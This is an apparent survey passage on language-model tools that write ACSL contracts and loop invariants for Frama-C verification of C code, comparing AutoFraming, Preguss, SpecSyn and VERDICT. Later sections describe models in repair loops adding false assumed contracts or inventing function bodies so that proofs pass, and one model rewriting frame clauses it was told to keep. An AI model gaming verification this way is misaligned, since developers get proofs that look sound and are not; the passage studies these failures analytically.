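`\at(a[k], Pre)` is the value `a[k]` had when the function was called. A person reading the loop takes this for granted, and a model can easily omit it.

Loop invariants for linked structures must also describe the shape of those structures. *Towards General Loop Invariant Generation* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a loop that reverses a linked list. Partway through, one pointer leads to the part already reversed and another to the rest. The invariant must state that both parts are well-formed lists and that they share no nodes, because if they did, a write to one could corrupt the other.

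Liu and colleagues' benchmark has 312 programs with lists, trees or hash tables, including 83 from the Linux kernel and other system software. The invariants only had to establish memory safety and the shape of the data, not, for example, that a reversed list has the right order. GPT-4 solved 12.5% of the programs in one attempt and 17.7% in eight. SLING, which doesn't use a language model, solved 12.8% in one attempt. Liu and colleagues reached 38.8% by stepping through the loop body several times with symbolic values and having a small fine-tuned model generalize the pattern. Fan and colleagues used more recent models than GPT-4 on a different set of programs and did no better, verifying 11.4% of the VeriFast functions with loops.

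Nested loops are harder because their invariants depend on each other. Li and colleagues tried LORIS's method by hand, using Gemini 3 Flash, on a program that computes a greatest common divisor. The outer loop copies `a` into `c`, and the inner loop repeatedly subtracts `b` from `c`. The model gave the inner loop the invariant `c >= 0`, but Frama-C could not prove it on entry because the outer invariant did not state that `a` is non-negative. The model had relied on the value of `c` at the start of the program. After feedback, it added `a >= 0` and `b >= 0` to the outer loop, and the proof succeeded. This example shows that the method can work on nested loops, but it does not measure how often the method succeeds.

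Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on 110 Dafny programs, many of which search, sort or filter arrays. Together, the two models solved 50.9% at the first attempt and 98.2% within eight repairs. Dafny arrays carry their own length and the language has no pointer arithmetic, whereas in C the annotator also has to state how much memory each pointer covers and which regions may overlap. The results suggest that array invariants are becoming manageable for newer models in a language that is easier to reason about than C, but they don't test whether models can write the memory conditions that C requires.

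### The frame problem

To verify a function that calls another, one must know what the callee leaves unchanged. *Uniqueness is Separation* (2026) explains that this is hard in ordinary Hoare logic because the logic treats the heap as a single structure. After any write to the heap, one must re-establish every fact about it, including facts about memory that the write did not touch, which is known as the frame problem.

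Separation logic solves the frame problem with the frame rule: if {P} f {Q} holds, so does {P * R} f {Q * R}, where R describes memory separate from the memory in P. In ACSL, the annotator has to list the locations the code writes in an `assigns` clause, and can omit some of them or include locations the code doesn't write.

Suppose that a global variable `limit` is 100 and that `main` calls `clamp_all(b, 3, 6)` with `b = {5, 2, 9}`. Four different frame conditions would have these effects:

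| `assigns` clause of `clamp_all` | Accuracy | Effect in `main` |
|---|---|---|
| None | Makes no claim | Any memory may have changed, so the verifier forgets that `limit` is 100 |
| `a[0 .. n-1], limit` | True but loose | The verifier forgets `limit` but keeps facts about other memory |
| `a[0 .. n-1]` | Exact | The verifier still knows that `limit` is 100 |
| `a[0 .. n-2]` | False | The verifier concludes that `b[2]` is still 9 |

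A missing or loose clause is safe, but it may make `main` impossible to verify because the verifier loses facts required for the proof. Whoever wrote `clamp_all` may not notice, since the proof of `clamp_all` can still succeed.

A false clause is much worse. In the last row, the verifier derives from the frame condition that `b[2]` is 9 and from `capped` that it is at most 6. From this contradiction, the verifier can prove anything about the rest of `main`. WP would catch the mistake when checking the body of `clamp_all`, because the loop writes to the last cell, but the mistake would go undetected if the function were external and its body unavailable.

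### AutoFraming

Most tools that write ACSL check frame conditions only by whether the proofs succeed. In *AutoFraming*, Zhou and colleagues, who also developed AutoACSL, treat frame conditions as a separate task and begin with an example of what a successful proof can miss.

The function `parse_value` takes a pointer `buf`, a length `len` and a pointer `eaten`, and is supposed to store the sum of the first two values of `buf` in `*eaten`. It returns an error code if `len` is below 2 or either pointer is null. Otherwise it assigns `buf[0]` to `*eaten` and then adds `buf[1]` to it. Preguss, an earlier tool that writes contracts to rule out runtime errors, required valid pointers and added `assigns *eaten`. WP proved every goal. But if `buf` is {3, 5} and a caller passes the address of `buf[1]` as `eaten`, the first assignment overwrites the 5 with 3, so the function stores 6 instead of 8.

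The clause `assigns *eaten` is true even for this call. What the contract lacks is a precondition that the two regions do not overlap. WP did not need one because the contract made no claim about the sum. With a postcondition that `*eaten` is the sum of the two original values, the proof would have failed and revealed the problem. AutoFraming adds the precondition directly and also states which inputs the written value depends on:

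```c
requires \separated(buf + (0 .. len-1), eaten);
assigns *eaten \from buf[0 .. len-1], len;
```

AutoFraming produces these clauses in three stages. It starts with functions that call no others, so that verified contracts are available when it reaches their callers.

1. It builds a code property graph, as AutoACSL does. From the graph it extracts the parameters and globals that the function uses, the range of memory it accesses through each pointer, the locations it writes, and the inputs that can affect each write. It also finds pairs of pointers whose overlap could change what the function writes.
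2. Fixed rules turn this information into `\separated` preconditions and `assigns ... \from` clauses. The language model has no part in this stage.
3. The model writes the rest of the contract around these clauses, including the loop annotations, and repairs it using Frama-C's feedback. AutoFraming accepts a revision only if it keeps the frame clauses, leaves out no `assigns` clause, and proves at least one more goal without losing any.

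For `clamp_all`, the rules would produce `assigns a[0 .. n-1] \from a[0 .. n-1], n, hi`. They would add no `\separated` clause because the function has only one pointer. The `\from` inputs include those that decide whether a write happens. If a function writes 1 or 2 to `*out` depending on `flag`, `*out` depends on `flag` even though neither assignment mentions it.

Zhou and colleagues count a function's frame conditions as free of errors if they pass three checks:

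- Frama-C gives no warning that an `assigns` clause is missing or incomplete.
- WP proves every goal for `assigns` and `loop assigns` within 30 seconds.
- Eva, Frama-C's value analysis plug-in, finds no mismatch between the declared inputs and those that the code uses.

The checks covered 84 functions from real C systems (including embedded operating systems, a certificate parser and encryption code) and 51 small functions from Frama-C teaching material.

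| Tool | Real-world functions passed, of 84 | Academic functions passed, of 51 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoSpec | not tested | 23 |
| Preguss | 28 | 41 |
| AutoFraming with GPT-5.2 | 77 | 48 |
| AutoFraming with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78 | 49 |

Comparing 78 with 28 overstates the advance, because neither AutoSpec nor Preguss was built to pass these checks. Of Preguss's 56 failures on the real-world functions, 51 were warnings about missing or incomplete clauses, and 5 were failed frame checks. Zhou and colleagues also treat a missing `\from` as an error, although a clause that lists the right locations already specifies which memory stays the same across the call.

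AutoFraming's ablation gives a fairer baseline. When the model repaired frame conditions from Frama-C's feedback alone, without the graph or the fixed rules, 53 of the 84 functions passed. AutoFraming's own techniques therefore account for 25 of the 50 additional functions. Nearly all of this gain depended on the fixed rules. When the model had the information from the graph but wrote the clauses itself, 54 functions passed, one more than with feedback alone.

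Preguss's low score reflects a real weakness in its contracts. WP proved 94.0% of their goals, but only a third of the functions had frame conditions that passed. A missing clause produces no goal, so the share of goals proved cannot reveal the omission. When Zhou and colleagues used AutoFraming to improve Preguss's contracts, 80 of the 84 functions passed. The number of goals rose from 1,378 to 1,687 and the share proved rose to 96.8%, so the improvement did not come from weakening the contracts.

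The benchmark leaves out functions whose contracts need recursive predicates, such as those for linked lists. Zhou and colleagues report that Preguss passed on 3.3% of these functions but give no rate for AutoFraming. The checks do not test whether a precondition is stricter than necessary. For example, the `\separated` clause for `parse_value` forbids overlap even when `len` is 1 and the function returns without writing anything.

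AutoFraming failed on six real-world functions with Gemini 2.5 Pro and on seven with GPT-5.2. Zhou and colleagues attribute the failures to two causes, one of which is the verifier. The function `memb_alloc` writes to an array whose length is stored in a structure field that can change at run time. AutoFraming produced the right range, but Frama-C could not confirm that it was complete.

The other cause is that the model sometimes rewrites the frame clauses it was told to keep. The function `set_iv` fills 16 bytes using four separate writes, and the rules correctly produced the single range `iv[0..15]`. Gemini kept this range, and WP proved it immediately. GPT-5.2 split it into four ranges to match the four writes, and WP timed out. AutoFraming accepted the change because it rejects weaker frame clauses but can accept equivalent ones that are harder to prove.

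## Contracts along chains of calls when all the code is available

A verifier uses a loop invariant only inside the function that contains the loop, but it uses a function's contract at every call. WP can therefore prove that a function meets its contract even when the contract is useless to the function's callers or impossible for them to satisfy.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Tale of 1001 LoC*, illustrate this with a function that returns its argument:

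```c
int id(int x)   { return x; }
void one(void)  { int x = id(1); int y = 1 / x; }
void zero(void) { id(0); }
```

The program is safe, because `one` divides by 1. WP can prove each of the following contracts for `id`, but only one works for both callers.

| Contract of `id` | Effect in `one` | Effect in `zero` |
|---|---|---|
| No clauses | WP cannot rule out a division by zero | No problem |
| `ensures \result == x` | WP proves that the division is safe | No problem |
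| The same, with `requires x != 0` | WP proves that the division is safe | WP cannot prove the precondition, because the argument is 0 |

A model could easily add the extra precondition in the last row by mistake after seeing the division in `one`. But a tool cannot delete every precondition that some caller violates. Wang and colleagues give another example, a function that computes an absolute value by returning `-x` for negative `x`. The negation overflows for the smallest `int`, so the function needs the precondition `x > INT_MIN`. If a caller passes `INT_MIN`, the failed precondition reveals a real bug.

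### Preguss

Like AutoSpec, most tools that handle several functions annotate callees before callers, so that each caller's proof can use finished contracts. Preguss, by Wang and colleagues, applies this order to programs of more than 1,000 lines, but aims only to rule out runtime errors.

1. One of Frama-C's analysis plug-ins, Eva or RTE, inserts an assertion before each operation that might cause a runtime error. Preguss also records every call, because the callee's precondition will have to hold there.
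2. Preguss puts all these checks in a queue, with those in callees first. Each check comes with only the function that contains it and that function's direct callees, which keeps the prompt short.
3. If WP cannot prove a check, the model sees the function and the failed goal. It writes preconditions, `assigns` clauses and loop annotations for the function. It does not see the callers, so that it won't tailor the preconditions to particular calls.
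4. The model then sees the direct callees too. It may add postconditions and loop invariants to them, but no preconditions.
5. Preguss deletes any new clause that WP cannot prove, except preconditions, which it checks later at the calls. If a check is still unproved after two rounds, Preguss assumes that it holds and adds it to a list for a person to review.

For the division in `one`, the model first proposes `x != 0` as a precondition of that function, but Frama-C rejects it because `one` has no parameter `x`. The model then proposes several postconditions for `id`. WP rejects `\result != 0`, which is false for `id(0)`, and proves `\result == x`, which is enough to show the division is safe.

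If all the assumptions on the list hold and the analyzer has missed no possible error, the program has no runtime errors. Preguss does not handle recursive functions, because WP does not fully support verifying them.

On AutoSpec's 51 small programs, Preguss with Claude Sonnet 4 ruled out runtime errors in 80% of attempts on average, compared with 33% for AutoSpec. Giving AutoSpec the same runtime-error assertions raised its rate only to 42%, so most of Preguss's advantage came from how it used the assertions.

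Wang and colleagues also ran Preguss three times on each of four larger programs. The numbers in the last two columns are averages.

| Program | Lines | Functions | Checks proved | Clauses an expert then changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contiki, an encryption module | 544 | 10 | 94.7% | 12 |
| X.509 parser, one module | 1,199 | 20 | 86.6% | 40 |
| SAMCODE, spacecraft control | 1,280 | 48 | 87.9% | 44 |
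| Atomthreads, a scheduler | 1,451 | 40 | 78.1% | Not completed in five person-days |

For the first three programs, Wang and colleagues report that Preguss reduced human effort by 81% to 89%. They compare the number of clauses the expert changed with the number in a complete hand-written specification. This counts clauses, not hours, and finding one wrong clause can take longer than writing several routine ones. Many of the 251 clauses in the hand-written specification of the X.509 module are redundant, which makes the saving look larger. Preguss wrote an average of 122 clauses for this module, and the expert made about one change for every three of them.

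Preguss also found six real errors in SAMCODE, caused by two bugs. In one case, a function fills an array from a hardware port if enough data has arrived, and returns 1 if it did and 0 otherwise. Its caller read the array without checking the returned value. Preguss wrote a postcondition that the array is initialized if the function returns 1. WP proved this but could not prove that the caller's read was safe. A person reading the postcondition could see that the caller needed to check the returned value.

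### SpecSyn

*SpecSyn* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also starts with callees, but it treats functions that call each other recursively as a single segment. For each segment, a model first writes a plan in English for the contracts and invariants that later proofs will need. It then writes the annotations one location at a time, with up to five rounds of repair.

After WP has proved the annotations, SpecSyn tests how much they guarantee. It makes small changes to the code, such as replacing an operator or deleting a statement, and checks whether WP can still prove the same annotations. If WP can, the annotations do not rule out that changed version. SpecSyn accepts the annotations once they rule out at least 75% of the changed versions. Otherwise, it shows the model a version they did not rule out and asks for a clause that excludes it.

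For `clamp_all`, one such change deletes the `if`, so the loop writes `hi` into every cell. The contract from the worked example allows this, so SpecSyn would require a stronger postcondition before reaching any caller that might need one. But the test compares the contract only with the existing code, so it can also lead the model to describe a bug as correct behavior.

Ma and colleagues tested SpecSyn on 50 programs that had reference specifications and averaged 456 lines. With GPT-5, 97% of the generated clauses were correct, and they covered 76% of the reference clauses. Preguss's clauses were almost as accurate, at 94%, but covered only 31%. When SpecSyn received whole programs instead of segments, correctness fell to 77% and coverage to 60%. Without the test for weak annotations, coverage fell from 76% to 63%.

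The two tools' strengths also show in a second experiment, which counted how many target assertions WP could prove using each tool's annotations:

| Target assertions | Number | SpecSyn | Preguss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional behavior of three programs | 608 | 560 | 85 |
| Runtime errors in three programs | 544 | 324 | 337 |
| Small programs, mostly needing loop invariants | 269 | 138 | 88 |
| All | 1,421 | 1,022 | 510 |

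Preguss does well on the runtime errors it was built for, but its contracts specify little about what functions compute. SpecSyn produces stronger contracts but takes longer, averaging about two hours and 350 verifier calls per file, compared with 85 minutes and 345 calls for Preguss.

### Where the fixed order gets stuck

A tool that processes callees first writes most of a function's contract before it analyzes the callers. Preguss can still add a postcondition to a direct callee, but if proving that postcondition requires a stronger guarantee from a function one level further down, Preguss cannot add that guarantee. It also cannot loosen a callee's precondition. SpecSyn does not revisit a segment after finishing it.

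SpecAgent, a later tool from the group behind SpecSyn, can revise finished contracts and return to the planning stage if a weakness involves several functions. In Ma and colleagues' tests, it proved all 140 runtime-error targets in a module of the X.509 parser, compared with 126 for SpecSyn and 125 for Preguss.

### How VERDICT coordinates its agents

VERDICT, by Lin and colleagues, assigns a separate AI agent to each function instead of following a fixed order. Only that agent may change the function's contract, but other agents can read it and request changes.

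All the agents can start at once, up to a limit on how many run in parallel. If a callee has no contract yet, the caller's agent reads the callee's body and writes a provisional one. It then annotates its own function, runs WP and publishes its contract. The caller's agent must later check its proof against the contracts that the callees' agents publish.

Agents coordinate through two kinds of messages:

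- A Supply goes up to a function's callers when its agent publishes a new contract. Each caller's agent checks whether its own proofs still hold.
- A Demand goes down to a callee when a caller needs a stronger postcondition or a weaker precondition. Before sending it, the caller's agent uses WP to check that the requested change would be enough. The callee's agent accepts if it can prove its function correct with the new contract.

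If a message causes a conflict, the agent first tries to resolve it within its function, for example with a better loop invariant. If that fails, it can strengthen the function's precondition, send Demands to its callees, or both. Since these steps can produce more messages, one change can affect functions many levels up or down the call chain.

The process ends when every agent either is idle with no messages waiting or has reached its limit of working rounds, which Lin and colleagues set at 24. This limit guarantees that the process ends, but some conflicts may remain unresolved.

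### Three conflicts in one small program

Lin and colleagues explain the messages using the program described earlier, in which `main` calls `reverse` and `reverse` calls `swap`. The final contracts are as follows, with the loop annotations left out:

```c
/*@ requires cells: \valid(a + i) && \valid(a + j);
    assigns a[i], a[j];
    ensures swapped: a[i] == \old(a[j]) && a[j] == \old(a[i]);
*/
void swap(int *a, int i, int j) {
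  int tmp = a[i];
  a[i] = a[j];
  a[j] = tmp;
}

/*@ requires array: n >= 0 && \valid(a + (0 .. n-1));
    assigns a[0 .. n-1];
    ensures reversed: \forall integer k;
      0 <= k < n ==> a[k] == \old(a[n-1-k]);
*/
void reverse(int *a, int n) {
  for (int i = 0; i < n / 2; i++)
    swap(a, i, n - 1 - i);
}

int main(void) {
  int a[3] = {1, 2, 3};
  reverse(a, 3);
  //@ assert a[0] == 3 && a[1] == 2 && a[2] == 1;
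}
```

In the first conflict, the callee guarantees too little. Suppose the agent for `reverse` initially publishes the postcondition `\true`, which is too weak to prove the assertion in `main`. The agent for `main` checks that the postcondition `reversed` would be enough and sends a Demand for it.

To prove `reversed`, the agent for `reverse` needs a loop invariant, such as one stating that after `i` iterations, the first `i` cells and the last `i` cells have exchanged their values and the cells between them are unchanged. WP needs both `swapped` and the `assigns` clause of `swap` to show that an iteration preserves this invariant. If either is missing, the agent sends its own Demand to `swap`.

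In the second conflict, the callee's precondition is too strict. Suppose `swap` also requires `i >= j`. For an array of three elements, `reverse` makes a single call, `swap(a, 0, 2)`, which violates this precondition because 0 is less than 2. The agent for `reverse` sends a Demand to remove the precondition. The agent for `swap` can accept because the function works for indices in either order.

In the third conflict, the caller requires too little. Suppose `reverse` has only the precondition `n >= 0`, so WP cannot prove `cells` at the call to `swap`. A Demand would not help, because `swap` writes to both cells and needs them to be valid. The agent for `reverse` must strengthen its precondition to `array`. It publishes the new contract, and a Supply prompts the agent for `main` to recheck its call. Since `main` declares an array of three elements, WP can prove the new precondition, and no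 other contract has to change. If `main` had received the array from its own caller, it might have needed a similar precondition, which that caller would then have to satisfy.

These conflicts can occur together. If `reverse` starts with both the weak postcondition and the weak precondition, the Demand from `main` leads the agent for `reverse` to strengthen both. The new precondition then goes back to `main` as a Supply. Any other callers of `reverse` must also satisfy it, even if they do not need the stronger postcondition.

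### Results on 15 programs

Lin and colleagues ran VERDICT, Preguss and SpecSyn three times each on 15 programs. They then checked every tool's output with the same WP settings. These are the results with Claude Opus 4.5, where the time is the geometric mean per program:

| Tool | Runtime-error goals proved | Specification goals proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERDICT | 99.9% | 94.5% | 12 min |
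| Preguss | 89.8% | 75.3% | 25 min |
| SpecSyn | 72.5% | 84.7% | 81 min |

VERDICT's rates with Claude Sonnet 4.6 were almost the same, at 99.8% and 95.2%.

The runtime-error goals are more useful for comparing tools, because Frama-C generates them from the code, which is the same for every tool. The specification goals cover loop annotations, postconditions, frame conditions and the callees' preconditions at calls. They come from each tool's own annotations, so a tool that writes weaker annotations has an easier task.

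All five researchers behind VERDICT had also worked on Preguss, so they probably ran it competently, but its result on Contiki was surprisingly low. WP proved 53.8% of the runtime-error goals in this comparison, whereas Wang and colleagues had reported that Preguss proved 94.7% of the checks. In the SpecSyn experiments, Preguss proved 103 of Contiki's 163 runtime-error targets (63%). The experiments used different models and slightly different sets of checks. Preguss also needs hand-written contracts for library functions that Contiki calls, and differences in those contracts could account for part of the gap.

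The largest of the 15 programs is the complete X.509 parser, which has 210 functions and about 20,000 lines after preprocessing. The next table lists some of the programs by call depth, the length of the longest chain of calls. Each pair of numbers gives the percentages of runtime-error goals and specification goals that WP proved using contracts written by Opus 4.5.

| Program | Call depth | Functions | VERDICT | Preguss | SpecSyn |
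|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cgl | 0 | 17 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Hypatia | 3 | 55 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 94.6 / 100 |
| Contiki | 4 | 10 | 100 / 98.3 | 53.8 / 38.6 | 33.9 / 47.9 |
| X.509 parser, first module | 8 | 20 | 100 / 100 | 98.6 / 87.1 | 90.6 / 87.0 |
| X.509 parser, second module | 10 | 53 | 100 / 99.2 | 96.2 / 81.1 | 45.0 / 72.3 |
| X.509 parser, complete | 16 | 210 | 100 / 90.6 | 58.3 / 59.6 | 23.5 / 45.8 |

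VERDICT took 339 minutes on the complete parser, while SpecSyn took about 18 hours and Preguss almost three days. The parser's original manual verification took five months. However, VERDICT's model calls on the parser cost 2.7 times as much as those of Preguss.

Both older tools get worse as the parser's call chains get longer, but the table alone does not show that depth is the cause, because the three deepest programs all come from this parser and the deeper ones also have more functions. Contiki is also hard for both tools, at a depth of only 4.

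### What happens without the messages

Stronger evidence comes from an ablation, in which Lin and colleagues removed parts of VERDICT and ran it again on the same programs. They used four shallow programs, with depths of up to 4, and the two X.509 modules. This is what happened to the two modules with Opus 4.5:

| Version | Specification goals proved | Demands sent |
|---|---|---|
| Complete VERDICT | 99.7% | 28 |
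| Without provisional contracts | Over 99% | 49 |
| Without Demands | 81% | None |

Neither change made much difference on the shallow programs. Without Demands, an agent cannot ask for a stronger postcondition or a weaker precondition, so the first two conflicts can remain unresolved. The drop from 99.7% to 81% shows that this often matters in the deeper modules. With Sonnet 4.6, the rate without Demands was 84%. Each version was run only once per model, but the drop is large and appears with both models.

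Removing the provisional contracts barely changed the quality, so their main benefit is speed. The second X.509 module took 150 minutes with one agent running at a time and 21 minutes with 32, about seven times faster. The agents' first round alone would have allowed a nineteenfold speedup, but they then had to revise contracts where their assumptions had been wrong. On Hypatia, which has shorter call chains, the total speedup was about twelvefold.

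Agents in deep programs also needed more rounds. After one round, fewer than half of the agents in the X.509 modules had proved all their goals and had no messages waiting. That share stopped rising after about eight rounds, compared with two to four for the shallow programs.

### What the unproved 9.4% means

For the complete X.509 parser, WP proved every runtime-error goal but left 9.4% of the specification goals unproved. The parser could still have runtime errors, because the proof of a runtime-error goal can depend on an unproved specification goal.

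The third conflict above shows how this can happen. If `reverse` requires only `n >= 0`, WP can prove that every memory access in `swap` is safe, because it assumes the precondition `cells` when checking the body of `swap`. `reverse` does not access the array directly, so it adds no unproved memory checks. WP can therefore prove every runtime-error goal in the program, although `reverse` could pass invalid pointers to `swap`. The only sign of the problem is the unproved precondition at the call, which counts as a specification goal.

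An unproved postcondition can have the same effect. Suppose a contract states that the callee returns a valid index, but WP cannot prove this. WP will still assume it when verifying the caller and may use it to prove that an array access is safe.

For the result to be sound, Lin and colleagues require every agent to have proved all its goals and have no messages waiting. The preconditions of the entry functions, which no other function in the program calls, must also hold. The complete parser does not meet these conditions because 9.4% of the specification goals are unproved, but a part of it may meet them if all the agents for that part have finished successfully. Lin and colleagues therefore claim that VERDICT rules out "nearly all" potential runtime errors in the parser.

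The 9.4% figure also doesn't estimate how much of the parser is unsafe. Some of the unproved goals may be true but too hard for the solvers, and others may be postconditions that no caller needs. But a single false precondition at a call could invalidate the safety proofs of several functions further down the call chain. The figure doesn't separate these cases. To find out which goals matter, someone would have to trace which runtime-error proofs depend on them, then prove or review those goals first.

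Even if WP had proved every goal, the result would depend on how other software uses the parser. For example, an entry function might require a pointer to at least `len` readable bytes, and a program that passes a shorter buffer could still cause an invalid read.

Even a complete proof would not show that the parser handles certificates correctly, because the experiment's fixed targets are runtime errors. A parser could avoid all of them and still accept every malformed certificate. A contract can also support a complete proof while omitting information that callers need for other purposes, as *AutoFraming* showed for Preguss's frame conditions.

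The 15 programs also contain no linked lists, trees or other recursive data structures, whose contracts need recursive predicates and lemmas. Lin and colleagues left out Atomthreads for this reason. Revising contracts across calls does not seem to solve this problem. SpecAgent can revise them too, but in Ma and colleagues' tests it proved 109 of the 239 runtime-error targets in Atomthreads, the same number as Preguss.

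## What goes wrong when a called function's code is missing

An agent in VERDICT can begin with a guessed contract for a callee because the callee's own agent later proves a contract against the callee's body. If the body is missing, WP cannot check the guess. The caller's proof then depends on an assumed contract, which the verifier uses at the call without proof that the callee meets it.

### Three ways for code to be missing

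The consequences depend on what is available outside the prompt:

- The callee's code exists, but the prompt leaves it out, perhaps because the project is too large. The model has to guess, but the developer can still give the callee to WP, which will fail to prove a contract that the body violates.
- Only a header or documentation exists, as with a library that a vendor ships in compiled form. The model can use the function's name, its parameter types and its documented behavior. WP can check that each call satisfies the precondition, but not that the library keeps its side of the contract.
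- Nothing exists except the call, for example because someone copied one source file out of a larger project. The model has to guess the function's declaration as well as its contract.

When even the header is missing, Frama-C cannot process the file until someone, often the model, writes a replacement. The *Frama-C User Manual* (Correnson, Cuoq and colleagues, 2026) explains that Frama-C uses its own standard library headers instead of the system's, and that by default it stops if it cannot find a header the code includes. A mistake in the replacement can change the program that WP verifies. Suppose the code writes to `table[SAMPLE_CHANNEL]`, where `table` has 16 cells. If the model's header defines `SAMPLE_CHANNEL` as 3, WP can prove that the write is safe, even if the vendor's header defines it as 20.

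Standard functions such as `memcpy` are less of a problem, because Frama-C's library includes contracts for some of them. These contracts are also assumed, and Correnson and colleagues tell users to proofread them. They also warn that the library's constants mostly follow GNU/Linux and may differ from the target system's.

### What Frama-C assumes about an unknown function

Under ACSL, a function with neither a body nor an `assigns` clause may change any memory. Correnson and colleagues point out that this rule would stop any analysis at the first call to such a function. Frama-C therefore generates the clauses that its plug-ins need.

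Take an external function `read_sample`, which reads a sensor, stores the reading in `*out` and returns 0 if it succeeded. If the developer provides only its declaration, the contract that Frama-C generates for WP amounts to this:

```c
/*@ terminates \true;
    exits \false;
    assigns \result, *out;
*/
int read_sample(int *out);
```

The first two clauses specify that the function always returns to its caller, so it neither runs forever nor ends the program. Frama-C infers the third from the parameters, since a function that receives a pointer may write through it. Without an `ensures` clause, WP has no information about the reading.

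In the WP manual, Baudin and colleagues call the inferred frame condition unsafe and tell users to check the warnings about it. One reason is that a declaration does not show which global variables a function modifies. Suppose the sensor library has a global variable `sample_gain`, and a caller sets it to 4, calls `read_sample` and then divides by `sample_gain`. Since the inferred frame condition does not include `sample_gain`, WP assumes it is still 4 and proves the division safe. If the real library adjusts the gain automatically and can set it to 0, the proof is wrong.

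Frama-C once made a much stronger assumption by mistake. pherrmann (2011) reported in *bad default assigns generation* that the tool had added `assigns \nothing` to `copy`, a function with no code. The developers fixed this in the October 2011 release.

The option `-generated-spec-mode safe` sets a more cautious default. Frama-C then assumes that a function without a body may change all memory and may never return. In the `sample_gain` example, WP could no longer prove that the division is safe or that the caller terminates. The safe mode also defines a default precondition of `\false`, which no reachable call can satisfy. However, the WP manual does not list preconditions among the clauses that WP asks Frama-C to generate.

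The expected output in Frama-C's tests includes two warnings about missing contracts. One appears when a function has neither code nor a specification, and the other when its contract lacks certain clauses. If a model writes a complete contract for the function, Frama-C has no clauses to generate and issues neither warning, even if the contract is wrong. A wrong contract can therefore remove the only sign that something was missing.

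Frama-C records some of what a proof depends on. It marks the clauses it generates by default as "don't know", and its graphical interface distinguishes properties that are valid outright from those that are valid but have dependencies. A discharge rate does not reflect this difference, because WP generates no goals to check the postcondition or frame condition of a function without a body.

### Four guesses about one function

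This function calls `read_sample`, returns early if the call fails, and otherwise divides by the reading:

```c
int scaled(void)
{
  int x = 1;
  if (read_sample(&x) != 0)
    return -1;
  return 1000 / x;
}
```

Suppose a successful call can store any sensor reading from 0 to 1,023. The function then has a bug, because a reading of 0 causes a division by zero.

With the option `-wp-rte`, WP must prove that `x` is not zero at the division. Let `r` be the value that `read_sample` returns and `v` the value of `x` after the call. WP works backwards from the division and gets the condition `r == 0 ==> v != 0`, which must hold for every `r` and `v` that the contract allows. The next table shows the result for four contracts that a model might guess.

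| Guessed contract | What WP must prove for all `r` and `v` | Division goal | Real readings the proof leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| `assigns *out;` | `r == 0 ==> v != 0` | Unproved | No proof |
| `assigns *out; ensures *out >= 1;` | `v >= 1 ==> (r == 0 ==> v != 0)` | Proved | 0 |
| `assigns \nothing;` | `v == 1 ==> (r == 0 ==> v != 0)` | Proved | All except 1 |
| `assigns \nothing; ensures *out == 5;` | `(v == 1 && v == 5) ==> (r == 0 ==> v != 0)` | Proved | All |

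With the first contract, WP can infer only that `x` may have changed. Because the goal is unproved, the developer has a reason to check whether the library can report success and store a zero. An accurate contract, which limits successful readings to the range from 0 to 1,023, would also leave the goal unproved, because the code has a bug. If the developer adds a check for zero before the division, WP can prove the goal even with the first contract.

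The second contract is wrong about only one reading in 1,024, the one that causes the division by zero, so a few test runs might not reveal the mistake.

A model might write the third contract by inferring from a name that starts with `read` that the function changes nothing. WP then uses the old value of `x`, 1. It can also prove that `scaled` always returns -1 or 1000, which is false for most successful readings.

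In the fourth contract, the frame condition implies that `x` is still 1 after the call, but the postcondition implies that it is 5. No state satisfies both, so WP can prove anything about the code after the call, including that `scaled` returns 42. A caller that had already set `x` to 5 could use the contract without conflict, so someone who reviews it without looking at this call could easily miss the problem.

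WP's smoke tests, which are off by default, may catch the fourth contract, because they also look for unreachable code and this contract makes everything after the call unreachable. They cannot catch the second or third contract, because those are false but not contradictory.

The mistake is less obvious if the fourth contract's postcondition is changed to `\result == 0 ==> *out == 5`, which applies only when the call succeeds. WP then derives that the call always fails, since success would require `x` to be both 1 and 5. It therefore treats the division as unreachable and proves the division goal.

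### Visible and silent failures

WP checks the caller for every outcome that the callee's assumed contract allows for a given call, so a proof covers the real program only if that contract allows every outcome the real library can produce. When the callee has a body, WP establishes this by proving the callee's postcondition and frame condition, but without a body it must assume it.

If G is too large, WP may fail to prove something true about the caller, and the developer sees an unproved goal. A G that is too small makes the proof leave out executions that can happen, but the developer sees only a success. These effects are reversed for preconditions, because a precondition restricts the caller instead of the library.

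| Clause | Mistake that can leave a goal unproved | Mistake that can go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| `requires` | Includes a condition the library does not need | Omits a condition the library needs |
| `assigns` | Lists memory the library never changes | Omits memory the library changes |
| `ensures` | Omits a fact the caller needs | States something that is not always true |

For example, the sensor library might need a call to `sensor_init` before the first reading. If the assumed contract omits this precondition, WP can verify a program that never initializes the sensor.

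A repair loop makes silent failures more likely if the model can edit assumed contracts. When the model receives the unproved division goal in `scaled`, the easiest repair is to add `*out >= 1` to the contract of `read_sample`. If `read_sample` had a body, WP would fail to prove the new clause and the loop would continue. Without a body, WP assumes the clause and proves every goal, and the loop stops. The loop therefore corrects guesses that are too weak but can keep ones that are too strong, and extra attempts can raise the full-proof rate without making the contracts more accurate.

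### Invented headers and function bodies

Models can also invent missing code, as some did in the VeriFast experiment. The headers they invented stopped the code from compiling, but an invented function body can go unnoticed. Some models wrote such bodies even though Fan and colleagues' prompts included the necessary library files, which declared the functions.

Suppose a model adds this to the file that contains `scaled`:

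```c
int read_sample(int *out) { *out = 1; return 0; }
```

WP can now prove the postcondition `*out >= 1` instead of assuming it, but the proof is about a function that the finished program will not use. The result still looks more reliable than before, because there is no assumed contract to review and Frama-C gives no warning about missing code.

Fan and colleagues do not count invented bodies separately, but such bodies appeared in at most 4% of the outputs.

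### An audit of one agent's assumptions

In *Function Contracts and Beyond*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent, to use VST to verify the memory safety of 25 functions. The functions compute SHA-256 and SHA-224 hashes in openHiTLS, an open-source cryptographic library. OpenCode used GLM-5.3-Flash and served as a baseline for the team's own system, ACCORD. OpenCode stopped on its own after about six hours, having proved 11 of the 25 functions. Li and colleagues audited the files it had produced.

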